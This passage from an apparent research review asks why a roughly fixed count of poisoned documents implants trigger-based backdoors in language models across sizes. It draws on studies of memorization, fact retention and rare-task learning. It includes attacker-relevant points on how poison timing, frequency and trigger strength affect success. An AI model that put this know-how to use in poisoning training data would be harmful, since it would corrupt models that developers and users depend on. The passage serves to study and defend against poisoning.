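Wei and colleagues also trained six models with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and confined the insertions to one part of training. A model that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while one that saw them only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model that saw them throughout. In intermediate checkpoints, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose during the insertions, peaked at the end of them, and then decayed. Late copies led to more memorization even though the learning rate falls over training, which makes later updates smaller.

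An attacker whose poisons are scattered evenly through training avoids most of this loss. With 250 poisons, the last one arrives on average when only 0.4% of training remains. If all 250 were placed early, they might leave no backdoor in a model of this size. The timing runs used only the smaller size, so they don't show whether a larger model would retain more of the poisons, which is what matters for the memory explanation.

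Wei and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing memorization might also reduce vulnerability to poisoning, and they recommend dilution as one such method. Dilution should reduce memorization of exact text if a developer adds training data and keeps the model the same size. Enlarging the model as well cancels some or all of that reduction.

### Capacity in bits

Memorization can also be measured as the amount of information a model can hold. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens are unpredictable, so a model can encode them in fewer bits only by memorizing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. As the datasets grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off, at about 25 million bits for a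 model with 6.9 million parameters, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences.

The memorization limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter across model sizes, but this constant depends on the task and method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this figure alongside the estimate of 2 bits that the *Physics of Language Models* series obtained with synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits for very small networks trained on random labels. All three describe capacity as growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

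Capacity in this sense is unlikely to limit a backdoor. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest model in the poisoning experiments, with 600 million parameters, could hold about 2.2 billion bits. Even if all 420,000 tokens in the 250 poisoned documents were random and took 16 bits each, storing them word for word would use only 0.3% of that capacity. A link between one trigger and one behavior should take far less. Any advantage of larger models must therefore come from faster learning or less interference from the clean text, which contains far more information than any of these models can hold.

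Morris and colleagues also varied N and D together on real text, in what may be the closest parallel to the poisoning experiments. They fitted a formula for how well a model's losses reveal which texts it trained on. As printed, the formula uses capacity divided by dataset size, but the fitted constants make sense only with the ratio inverted. Either way, the prediction depends only on the ratio. They checked it on models with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters, and gave the larger model 12.6 times as many texts, in line with its size. The scores (F1, where 50 is chance) were similar in each pair:

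| Predicted for both | 124 million parameters | 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| 75 | 65.7 | 71.1 |
| 95 | 98.0 | 95.9 |

So dilution and size can nearly cancel for memory of exact text, which means *a* and *b* are about equal. If *Hubble*'s estimate of *a* applied here too, *b* would also lie between 0.6 and 1.0, well above the values consistent with the timing of the backdoors. But in this design every text in the dataset was meant to be remembered, whereas poison is a tiny part of an otherwise clean corpus. The models may also have read each text a different number of times.

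### From reciting a text to obeying a trigger

These measurements can help evaluate the memorization explanation by showing how fast models learn rare material and how well they retain it. A backdoor also has to work after text the model has never seen. The measurements cannot show whether a model will apply what it learned after such text, because the test supplies either the training text itself or its opening words.

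Wei and colleagues inserted texts into the training data that included questions from WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model has to work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Each sentence has a twin with a small change that reverses the answer, and they inserted only one of the two. The models did worse on the twins than on sentences unrelated to anything inserted, apparently because they had learned which answer went with the familiar wording and gave it even where the change had made it wrong. When the researchers inserted questions in multiple-choice format and tested them as sentences with a blank to fill, more copies led to lower accuracy.

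Varying the wording did not always help. Models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scored no better than chance on the original questions, although models trained on paraphrased biographies could answer questions about the people in them. The gibberish backdoor also worked on new excerpts, but its response hardly depends on the prompt, so it requires much less of the model than answering a WinoGrande question.

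## Experiments on facts seen only a few times

Facts are a closer comparison for a backdoor than memorized passages are, because a model has to recall them in response to unfamiliar wording. The poisoning results suggest that a backdoor requires a certain number of poisoned documents, regardless of corpus size. If learning a fact also requires a certain number of exposures, the two cases match directly. But if it requires a certain frequency, measured in exposures per billion tokens, then a fixed number should fail in a large enough corpus, unless larger models can learn from lower frequencies.

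### Questions about real facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied models that had already been trained. They searched training corpora for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence, and compared the number of these documents with how often models answered correctly. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of documents went from 10 to 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this model was over four times as accurate as a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

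Human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the remaining data. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, so the original probably learned the answers from those documents. Both models did badly on questions with few relevant documents, so the test is little help in judging the effect of a small number of exposures.

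The counts are also rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. And within one corpus, a fact with ten times as many documents is also ten times as frequent, so the results fit a threshold in either the number of documents or their share of the corpus. Researchers have to insert facts into the training data to separate the two.

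### What one exposure leaves behind

Chang and colleagues resumed training open OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from saved checkpoints. They wrote 120 passages about invented entities and divided them into three groups. Passages in the first group appeared in training once, those in the second ten times in identical form, and those in the third ten times in different paraphrases. Exposures were 100 steps, or about 420 million tokens, apart.

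After every training step, Chang and colleagues measured the log probability the model assigned to short phrases that completed a sentence. Some sentences came word for word from a passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements from the passage.

#### The jump

After a model sees a passage, the probability of the right phrase rises for several steps, because the optimizer carries part of each gradient into later steps. The gain is largest for exact sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combined statements. The first exposure to a passage produces the biggest gain, and each later one adds a roughly constant amount. When the passages varied in wording, the gap between exact sentences and paraphrases almost disappeared. The fact version of the hypothesis requires this gradual accumulation, which also occurs with varied text, the kind poisoned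 documents usually contain.

#### The decay

Chang and colleagues define retention R(t) as the share of the total gain in log probability that remains t steps after the last peak. Suppose that ten exposures made "Tarnmouth" eight times as probable after "Orsa Velling was born in". With a third of the gain left, it would still be twice as probable as before the first exposure. They found that retention falls along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

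R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −k · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

The paper does not specify the base of the logarithm, but its token counts make sense only with base 10. At the checkpoints trained on about 500 billion tokens, k was between 0.15 and 0.26 for both model sizes, so each tenfold increase in elapsed time removed 15 to 26 percentage points of the original gain. Most of the forgetting happens early, and the gain that remains after the first few hundred steps fades slowly.

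They call this a power law, but a true power law never reaches zero, as their straight line does. The difference matters because they extend the line to zero retention to estimate a learnability threshold, the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still accumulate knowledge of a fact. For the middle checkpoints, the line reaches zero after 13 to 52 billion tokens in the smaller model and 87 to 760 billion in the larger one. They followed the models for less than 7 billion tokens after the last exposure, so these figures are long extrapolations, and the threshold may not exist in this form.

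The average gaps between poisons in the poisoning runs, from 48 million to 1.04 billion tokens, lie within the period that Chang and colleagues measured, so a comparison with them can be less speculative. The table shows the values that their fitted lines give for these gaps. The ranges cover identical and paraphrased passages and all three kinds of test sentence.

| Model size | Gain retained after 48 million tokens | Gain retained after 1.04 billion tokens |
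|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 57–70% | 28–38% |
| 7 billion parameters | 63–84% | 43–50% |

The larger model retains more in every comparison at the longer gap, which supports the memory explanation. But the advantage is too small to do the whole job. Moving from the short gap to the long one costs the smaller model about 30 percentage points of retention on average, and moving to the larger model recovers a little under half of that. The rest would have to come from larger gains per exposure, which the 7-billion-parameter model did show. (The largest model in the poisoning runs was also 22 times the size of the smallest, whereas these two differ by a factor of seven.)

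The learning rate may explain part of the difference in retention. Chang and colleagues equalized it when they compared gains per exposure, but apparently not when they compared forgetting, and the smaller model's normal rate was higher. A higher rate makes every later update bigger, which should speed up forgetting.

Batch size had a stronger effect than model size. With 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure but retained only 7 to 14% of that gain after 1.04 billion tokens. Resetting the optimizer before these runs may explain some of this effect. Still, anyone who compares poisoning results across model sizes should check whether batch size changed too.

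The poisoned models also had much less training than the OLMo checkpoints, the earliest of which came after about 170 billion tokens. Three of the four compute-optimal models in the poisoning experiments finished training before that point. Results from the earliest checkpoint of the smaller OLMo model were so erratic that Chang and colleagues could fit hardly any forgetting curves to them, and they suggest that small models need more training before they can acquire facts stably. These curves may therefore be a poor guide to the smallest poisoned model, which was trained on only 12 billion tokens.

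### A threshold in count

When every fact is new to a model, it has to learn something else before it can store any of them. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models (44 million parameters by default) only on biographies of invented people. Each biography was worded differently every time it appeared, and the tests used sentence templates the model had not seen for that person.

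Learning went through three phases. The models quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their loss then stayed flat at the best level possible using only these statistics, without information about any individual. Finally, they began to link people to their own attributes.

The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. If the population doubles, each person appears half as often, and the plateau lasts about twice as long. Each person therefore appears about the same number of times before the plateau ends, which is a threshold in count. The plateau's length also depended more on the data than on model size. In the working formula, both exponents would be close to zero, as in the indifference reading of the poisoning experiments.

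Many of these exposures seem to be needed to learn a skill that all the facts share. Attention lets a model use earlier words, such as a person's name, to predict the next one. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model while forcing it to use the attention patterns of one that had already left the plateau, the plateau disappeared. During an ordinary plateau, a model seems to be learning to use the name, and until it does, errors in predicting the attribute do little to change what it stores about that person.

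The poisoning curves also have a flat start, but probably for a different reason. Ordinary web text also trains a model to look back at names and rare words. When Souly and colleagues used 500 poisons, their smallest model acquired the backdoor after reading only about 2.4 to 3 billion tokens, so any general skill it needed must have developed by then. The curves could instead start flat because the model needs a certain number of examples to connect this particular trigger to its behavior. Zucchet and colleagues offer a similar statistical explanation for their plateau, which is that a model has to see several biographies of a person before it can infer that the attributes belong to that person.

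### How many facts fit

Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store 2 bits per parameter for facts seen 1,000 times, and about 1 bit for facts seen 100 times. Each of the paper's invented biographies contains roughly 48 bits apart from the name, so a model with 100 million parameters could still learn the biographies of around two million people from 100 exposures each.

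These numbers measure how much a model learns when there are more facts than it can hold, which may well be the normal condition for facts on the web. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize everything in Wikidata, a public database. But the experiments do not measure how many exposures a model needs to learn a single fact when it has spare capacity, as it does when learning a backdoor.

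They do show that irrelevant text can greatly reduce how much a model learns from a given number of exposures. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were "junk", the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge from 100 exposures than it did without the junk. More exposures helped, but even with 1,000, in a run with 80 times as many tokens, it stored 1.3 times less than it had from 100 exposures without junk. Under the working formula, this puts b above about 0.5, higher than the bound of 0.31 from the timing of the backdoors.

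Adding a special token to the start of every useful document reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models evidently learned to favor marked documents without being instructed to. A trigger marks a poisoned document in a similar way, but the marker in these experiments appeared far more than 250 times.

### A threshold in frequency

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models of different sizes on web text mixed with varying shares of invented biographies. Recall of the biographies jumped abruptly as their share increased. With 320,000 biographies, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing until the biographies made up about 30% of its training tokens. With 1.28 million biographies, recall in a model with 410 million parameters jumped when their share was between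 30% and 40%.

Two of the runs with 410 million parameters show that the number of exposures alone cannot explain recall. In one, the model saw each biography about 100 times, once every 320 million tokens, and recalled about 80% of the facts. In the other, it saw each biography about 200 times, but only once every 640 million tokens, and recall stayed near zero. The 70-million-parameter model also recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures spaced 160 million tokens apart.

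#### Why a model leaves a fact unlearned

The explanation that Gu and colleagues give is an economic one. A model of limited capacity reduces its loss most by spending each bit where it saves the most. If a fact appears with frequency f, a bit spent on it saves f bits per training token on average. For web text, suppose that the loss falls with capacity M as

C + A/M^α

where C, A and α are constants. One more bit of capacity then saves αA/M^(α+1). The fact is worth storing only if f is larger than this, so the threshold frequency falls with capacity as 1/M^(α+1). A model may leave a fact unlearned even though it has enough capacity for all the facts in the set, because common text makes better use of the space. Huang and colleagues apply much the same reasoning to rare tasks.

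To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies, and found the frequency at which recall dropped below 80% for each model size. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on how the loss on web text fell with model size. For questions about real facts, they used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the popularity a fact needed to be recalled generally fell as models grew, though at different rates.

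#### What this predicts for poisons

A frequency becomes a count when multiplied by the number of training tokens. The measured exponent therefore gives

n* ∝ D / N^1.15

so b is 1 and a is about 1.15. In compute-optimal training, the two nearly cancel. From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the threshold count would fall by a little under 40%, which is easily within what the poisoning experiments allow. On this evidence alone, the memory explanation looks very good.

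A frequency threshold of this kind probably did not set the number of poisons needed in the poisoning runs on half and double the data. It predicts the flat result across model sizes, but when model size stays fixed it implies a b of 1, which is well above both bounds from those runs.

A likely reason is that the poisons were too frequent for the threshold to apply. Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model learned biographies that were repeated at intervals almost seven times as long as those between poisons in the 600-million-parameter model's training data. The 13-billion-parameter model's poisons were about three times as far apart as the repeated biographies. But the threshold frequency falls as a power of model size, and any exponent above about 0.34 would allow a 13-billion-parameter model to learn at that spacing. With the measured exponent, it could learn from exposures some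 17 billion tokens apart. This is a long extrapolation from models trained on hundreds of thousands of biographies, but the margin is wide.

Gu and colleagues' own results suggest that, above the threshold frequency, a model needs a fixed number of exposures to reach a given accuracy. As the share of biographies in the training data fell from 80% to 40%, the 70-million-parameter model needed proportionally more steps to reach the same accuracy, so the number of exposures stayed the same. Below 40%, the number of steps rose much faster, at least exponentially.

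This suggests how both kinds of threshold could exist. As long as a fact is common enough for a model of a given size, learning it depends on how many times the model has seen it. As the fact approaches the threshold frequency, the required count rises steeply, and below that frequency more training barely helps. The poisoning runs would then lie in the first region, where b is near zero, and model size would help mainly by keeping the threshold below the poisons' frequency. The attack should turn out very differently on a small model trained on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, because the poisons could become too rare for it to learn.

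### Is a poisoned document like a mention of a fact?

All of this assumes that a model learns about "marrowfinch" roughly as it learns about Orsa Velling. A mention of her birthplace gives the model perhaps five tokens of new information, while a poisoned document has hundreds of tokens of gibberish or German after the trigger. This difference might suggest that one poisoned document affects the model as much as a hundred mentions of a fact.

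That is surely too generous, because once a model has read a few words of German, it can predict more German without the trigger. Similarly, it can soon tell from a run of random tokens that more are likely to follow. The trigger is informative mainly at the point where the text changes. The later tokens may teach the model to produce better German or to recognize gibberish, but they do little to link either behavior to the trigger.

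Even so, the trigger probably reduces the loss more per bit of capacity than a fact does. Each bit stored about a birthplace reduces the loss by at most one bit when the birthplace comes up. If the link from trigger to gibberish took 20 bits to store and reduced the loss by 5 bits on each of the first 20 random tokens, it would reduce the loss by 100 bits per poisoned document, or five bits for every bit stored. By Gu and colleagues' reasoning, the model would then learn it at a fifth of the frequency that a fact requires. These numbers are invented, but a backdoor that reuses an existing ability should take few bits to store, so its threshold should be low.

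Facts also interfere with one another. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the fine-tuning seems to have damaged the stored associations. Mixing in biographies of the original people only partly reduced the forgetting. Clean web text contains no similar triggers to "marrowfinch" paired with different behaviors, so a backdoor should suffer less from this kind of overwriting than one biography among a million.

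Recalling a birthplace is also a stricter test than producing gibberish, because the model has to rank one town above hundreds of others, whereas almost any random output counts as gibberish. The language switch is a fairer comparison because the model has to produce one particular language, though it can still choose the words. For all these reasons, the number of exposures a fact needs is more likely to overestimate than to underestimate the number of poisons an attacker needs.

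## Experiments on rare tasks mixed into pretraining

Under the rule version of the hypothesis, a model learns a backdoor the way it learns any rule that it rarely sees examples of in training and must apply to new cases. Huang and colleagues mixed such rules into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and they proposed a theory of why small models fail to learn them.

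The theory starts from the observation that loss falls as a power law in model size. Even with unlimited data, a small model ends up with a higher loss than a large one, so the large model must learn some part of the data that the small one doesn't. The theory is an attempt to explain which part.

### Which features a narrow network keeps

The theory concerns a network much simpler than a language model. It takes in 1,024 numbers, compresses them into a smaller set, and uses that set to solve one of up to 32 regression problems. Each problem depends on its own block of the input, so learning one does not help with another. The network's width, w, is the size of the compressed set.

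Each feature of the input has a frequency π, which is how often its task comes up, and a strength λ, which is how much of the task's error disappears once the network carries the feature. Its utility is πλ. Huang and colleagues prove that a network of width w reaches its lowest possible loss by keeping the w features with the highest utility. A feature of a rare task therefore gets a place only if

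π_rare × λ_rare > μ_w

where μ_w is the utility of the weakest common feature that would otherwise fill the last place.

Suppose there are two common tasks, A and B, and one rare task, with these invented values:

| Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Task A, first feature | 0.70 × 1 | 0.70 |
| Task B, first feature | 0.25 × 1 | 0.25 |
| Task A, second feature | 0.70 × 0.25 | 0.175 |
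| Task B, second feature | 0.25 × 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Rare task, only feature | 0.05 × 1 | 0.05 |
| Task A, third feature | 0.70 × 0.0625 | 0.044 |

A network of width 4 does not learn the rare task, because four common features are worth more. A network of width 5 does learn it, because the rare task is worth slightly more than A's third feature. If the amount of common data doubles and no rare examples are added, the rare task's frequency falls to about 0.026. A's third feature is then worth more than the rare task, and the network needs a width of 6 to learn the rare task. If the number of rare examples doubled too, a width of 5 would be enough again.

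In simulations with 32 equally strong tasks of one feature each, a network of width w learned almost exactly the w most common tasks. When tasks needed different numbers of features, utility still predicted the order of learning, but frequency alone no longer did. Huang and colleagues extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, but the network still did no better than guessing the average on the tasks it had no room for.

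### How common tasks overwrite a rare one

The failure is not simply a matter of what a small network can represent, because a narrow network could solve the rare task if it gave up something more common. Huang and colleagues illustrate the competition with a single unit that can point towards a common task, a rare task or anywhere in between. Each example turns the unit slightly towards its own task. If the unit points almost entirely at the common task, the share of a small turn towards the rare task that survives G common examples is about

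e^(−2ηG)

where η is the step size. With η = 0.001, 37% survives 500 common examples and 14% survives 1,000. If rare examples are far apart, each one starts almost from nothing. With a second unit, the network can devote one to each task.

Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most a constant times the square root of their remaining error. A wide network removes nearly all of this error, after which common examples hardly move the parameters and the rare feature can build up undisturbed. A narrow network lacks the width to remove enough of it, so common examples keep moving the parameters.

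To test this, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Longer gaps weakened learning in networks of every width, but much more so in narrow ones, which lost almost everything they had learned from one of these batches before the next.

Gu and colleagues derive a similar frequency threshold by considering only which use of limited capacity gives the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues also explain how training produces such a threshold, and their link between retention and model size comes from that explanation.

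### Two invented rules in language models

For their language-model experiments, Huang and colleagues picked 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model reads two of these tokens and predicts one of two labels, depending on whether the first has the lower value. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" is the label for true. In the modular addition task, the model predicts the token whose value is the sum of the two tokens' values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

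Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The models were trained on half of them and tested on the other half, so memorizing the training pairs was not enough to do well on the test. The examples replaced the first few tokens of otherwise ordinary training sequences, at frequencies from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Huang and colleagues describe these as roughly a thousand examples per batch down to one every ten batches.

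The models had nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and used OLMo's architecture and training pipeline. They trained on up to 210 billion tokens. Because the learning-rate schedule was the same at every size, it cannot explain the differences between sizes, though it might explain those in Chang and colleagues' measurements of forgetting.

Larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where smaller ones failed, and also did well on the unseen pairs. On modular addition, only larger models trained at higher frequencies showed grokking, in which a model first fits its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones.

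The models also seem to have learned the rule itself. For the comparison task, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the network's internal values that represented a token's place in the order. In 96% of cases, replacing one token's value along this direction with another's changed the model's answer as the rule required.

These experiments suggest that memorizing individual examples is a step towards learning a rare rule. The model would keep traces of each example until it had enough to combine into a general rule. If so, the string and rule versions of the backdoor hypothesis could describe different stages of the same process.

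#### Speed and failure

The effect of model size depended on how rare the comparison task was. When the task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on it at a given loss on ordinary text, and larger models differed only in lowering both losses faster. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped following this pattern one after another, and their loss on the task leveled off.

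That leveling off is better evidence for a frequency threshold than the failures at low frequencies. In runs of the same length, a task at a tenth of the frequency also has a tenth as many examples, so either the lower frequency or the smaller number of examples could explain a failure. But a small model whose loss has leveled off is still training on new examples without improving. Huang and colleagues also compared models trained with equal compute, again with one example per batch. The larger models reached a lower task loss, even though they had trained on less text and therefore on fewer examples.

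Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for two other rules. One was calculating the slope of a line between two points, where the training examples covered less than 5% of the possible problems. The other was finding the largest number in a list of 30, which has about 10⁶⁰ possible inputs. A model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy on that task after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples, which made up less than 0.01% of its training tokens. The smallest model in the poisoning experiments was more than eight times as large, and its poison rate was about a third of 0.01%. A simple enough rule can therefore be learned even when it is quite rare in the training data.

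### Gaps and gradient overlap

Huang and colleagues repeated the withholding test in language-model pretraining. They inserted 1 comparison example in every batch, 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth batch. Small gaps between these batches barely changed the final loss on the task, but large gaps raised it. The runs used sequences of 512 tokens, so a gap of 100 batches was about 52 million tokens, close to the 48 million between poisoned documents in the smallest poisoned model's training. The two cases match only loosely, since the examples came 100 at a time and the poisoned documents came one at a time.

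At this longest gap, larger models retained more between deliveries. To find out why, Huang and colleagues measured interference between the task and ordinary text in models with 20 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. They located the neurons with the largest task gradients in the first feed-forward layer, where the comparison rule mainly operates. They then calculated the direction in which changing those neurons' weights would most improve performance on all 10,000 pairs. They compared this direction with each batch's actual gradient using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

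When a batch contained the task, its gradient had a similarity of 0.08 ± 0.02 to the task direction in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the smallest model, the similarity varied widely from batch to batch. The part of the gradient that came from ordinary text had a similarity to the task direction of 0.10 ± 0.09 in the smallest model and an average of less than 0.0001 (± 0.02) in the largest.

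A positive average means that ordinary text happened to push the small model towards the task on average, which would do no harm by itself. The large variation is the evidence for interference, because an effect that changes with every batch can undo what the model learned from the last task examples.

These measurements support only part of the theory. The theory says that gradients from common text become weaker in a large model, but cosine similarity ignores a gradient's length. The reduced overlap might also have a simpler cause, because unrelated directions overlap less in a space with more dimensions, and the largest of the three models is about 11 times as wide as the smallest. If Huang and colleagues compared the same number of neurons at each size, the difference in width alone would reduce random overlap by a factor of about 3.3, which is most of the observed drop in variation from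 0.09 to 0.02. Under this explanation, larger models would still have less interference, but they would not need to learn common text first.

### From a task's frequency to a poison count

The utility condition extends naturally to poisoning, though this goes beyond anything Huang and colleagues tested. If n poisoned documents are scattered through D tokens of training text, their frequency is n/D. The backdoor gets a place in the network only if (n/D) × λ is greater than μ_w, which gives a threshold count of

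n* = D × μ_w / λ

For a model of fixed size, μ_w and λ stay roughly constant as clean data grows. The threshold count then rises in proportion to D, so the data exponent b is 1. This relationship applies only near the frequency threshold.

The frequency limit can be very sharp. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues kept biographies at 20% of the training data but varied the number of people described. With 720,000 people, a model with 410 million parameters recalled about 40% of the facts. With 800,000, which made each person only 10% rarer, it recalled about 1%.

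#### How size enters

The effect of model size depends on how quickly μ_w falls as the network grows. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. If these frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss. They tentatively found such a power law in language models.

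In this picture, μ_w can be read from the slope of the loss curve, because the last place in the network is worth whatever loss it saves. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as 1/N^α, where N is the number of parameters, and that the number of places grows as N^g. Loss then falls as the number of places to the power −α/g. Differentiating this gives the worth of the last place, and expressing the result in terms of N gives

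μ ∝ 1/N^(α+g)

The size exponent a is therefore α + g. In compute-optimal training, where D grows in proportion to N, the threshold count scales as N^(1−α−g). The count falls with scale if α + g > 1, stays constant if α + g = 1, and rises if α + g < 1.

The value of g depends on which resource a feature uses. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes that each skill uses a fixed number of parameters, so g is 1. In Huang and colleagues' simplified network, a feature uses one unit of width. Width grows roughly as the square root of the parameter count N when depth is fixed, and as the cube root when depth and width grow together. Their language models with 300 million to 4 billion parameters all have 16 layers, and width increases 4-fold across them while the parameter count increases nearly 13-fold.

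The table shows how the threshold count changes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using α = 0.283, the value Gu and colleagues fitted to their web text.

| What one feature takes up | g | Size exponent a | Change in threshold count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of parameters | 1 | 1.28 | Falls to 0.42 times its starting value |
| One unit of width, fixed depth | 1/2 | 0.78 | Rises 1.9-fold |
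| One unit of width, depth growing too | 1/3 | 0.62 | Rises 3.3-fold |

The poisoning experiments would have revealed a change larger than 2.5-fold in either direction, so they conflict only with the last row. The exponent of 1.15 that Gu and colleagues measured for biographies is closest to the first row, which suggests that parameter count is a better guide than width, at least for facts. But the theory doesn't require α + g to equal 1, so it is consistent with a threshold count that stays flat as models grow and equally consistent with one that rises or falls moderately.

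#### Two limits

The same kind of theory also allows for a threshold in the number of examples. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a scaling exponent of α for models limited by size and α/(1+α) for models limited by data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* concludes that parameter capacity and the amount of unique data jointly limit which skills a model learns.

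For a backdoor, this suggests that n* is roughly the larger of a fixed count and D × μ_w / λ. The runs with half and double the data bound b well below 1, which suggests that the fixed count is the larger of the two.

### Whether poisons are worth more than task examples

The 250 poisons were rarer than any of the examples in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where the lowest frequency was one every 42 million tokens. The poisons were 48 million tokens apart in the training data for the smallest poisoned model and about a billion apart for the largest. This may not have made them too rare to learn, because utility depends on strength as well as frequency, and one poisoned document probably offers a much larger reduction in loss than one comparison example.

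Once a model has learned that a comparison example ends in one of two labels, knowing the order of the tokens saves it at most one bit per example. Knowing how to do modular addition saves up to 6.6 bits per example, because there are 100 possible answers. If knowing the trigger saves 100 bits per poisoned document, as assumed earlier, the 250 documents save 25,000 bits in total, which is the most that 25,000 comparison examples could save.

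| | Tokens of training text per bit saved |
|---|---|
| Backdoor, 12 billion tokens of training | 480,000 |
| Backdoor, 260 billion tokens of training | 10.4 million |
| Comparison task, 10 examples per batch | 420,000 |
| Comparison task, 1 example per batch | 4.2 million |
| Comparison task, 1 example every 10 batches | 42 million |

On these figures, the backdoor in the smallest poisoned model is worth about as much as a comparison task with ten examples per batch. At that rate, model size affected only how fast the models learned the task. The backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model is worth less than the task at one example per batch, the rate at which small models began to fail. But the 13-billion-parameter model is nearly three times as large as any that Huang and colleagues trained, so its threshold for learning should be lower.

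The figure of 100 bits is invented, and using 10 bits instead would move both backdoors down the scale by a factor of ten. The table also leaves out the backdoors' advantage of needing fewer features than the other tasks. To compare two tokens, a model has to learn an order for a hundred unrelated tokens, and modular addition requires several features working together. A backdoor needs little more than a link from one trigger to something the model can already do. Its strength is concentrated in few features, so each has a better chance of displacing a common feature.

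Researchers could test whether strength matters by varying how much gibberish follows the trigger while keeping the length and number of poisoned documents fixed. Cutting the gibberish from 20 tokens to 5 should raise the number of documents an attacker needs near the frequency threshold, but make less difference well above it. By the same reasoning, a backdoor with a subtle effect, such as a slight preference for one word over another, would reach the frequency limit much sooner than one that produces gibberish.

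### Extreme rarity and full models

Even at the lowest frequency they tested, Huang and colleagues trained a model on about 5,000 short examples over their longest run of 50,000 batches. That is 20 times the number of poisoned documents that implanted the backdoors. The training half also contained 5,000 pairs, so each appeared about once. The researchers chose frequencies comparable to those of tasks that OLMo models learn naturally, and they warn that extremely rare tasks may behave differently.

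The optimizer is one reason this could happen. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that learning time is inversely proportional to a skill's frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, where a rare skill produces a proportionally weak signal. Optimizers such as AdamW, which Huang and colleagues used to train their simplified network, rescale each parameter's updates according to the size of its recent gradients, so an occasional large gradient can have more or less effect than its frequency suggests. This could change how many poisoned documents a model needs before it learns a backdoor, even if the optimizer did not affect which features the network eventually keeps.

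Huang and colleagues also say they did not test larger models or overtrained models. Many of their models were overtrained by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, though. Training on 210 billion tokens gives about 45 tokens per parameter for the largest model and about 7,300 for the one with 20 million parameters. They presumably mean models of practical size trained on trillions of tokens.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, give some reason to expect models close to capacity to retain rare material badly. They found that such a model could not absorb new information without overwriting old knowledge. Mixing in text the model had generated nearly eliminated forgetting when the model had spare capacity, but not when it was nearly full. Their experiments used fine-tuning, so they tested whether new material displaces old, whereas a backdoor planted during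 pretraining has to survive continued training on ordinary text.

Results from a fixed dataset may also not carry over to compute-optimal training. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) studied how training on one kind of data impairs later learning of another. In small image classifiers, the impairment almost disappeared as the networks became wider, and wider networks generally reused fewer of the units most active on the early data. But they also trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, increasing the data along with model size. At all three sizes, early training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish led to a higher loss on English. The language-model experiments used whole bodies of text that made up half of training, rather than a few rare examples. Still, if larger models suffer less interference because they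 have spare capacity, that advantage should shrink when the amount of text they have to learn grows with them.

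## Backdoor experiments that change model size or clean data

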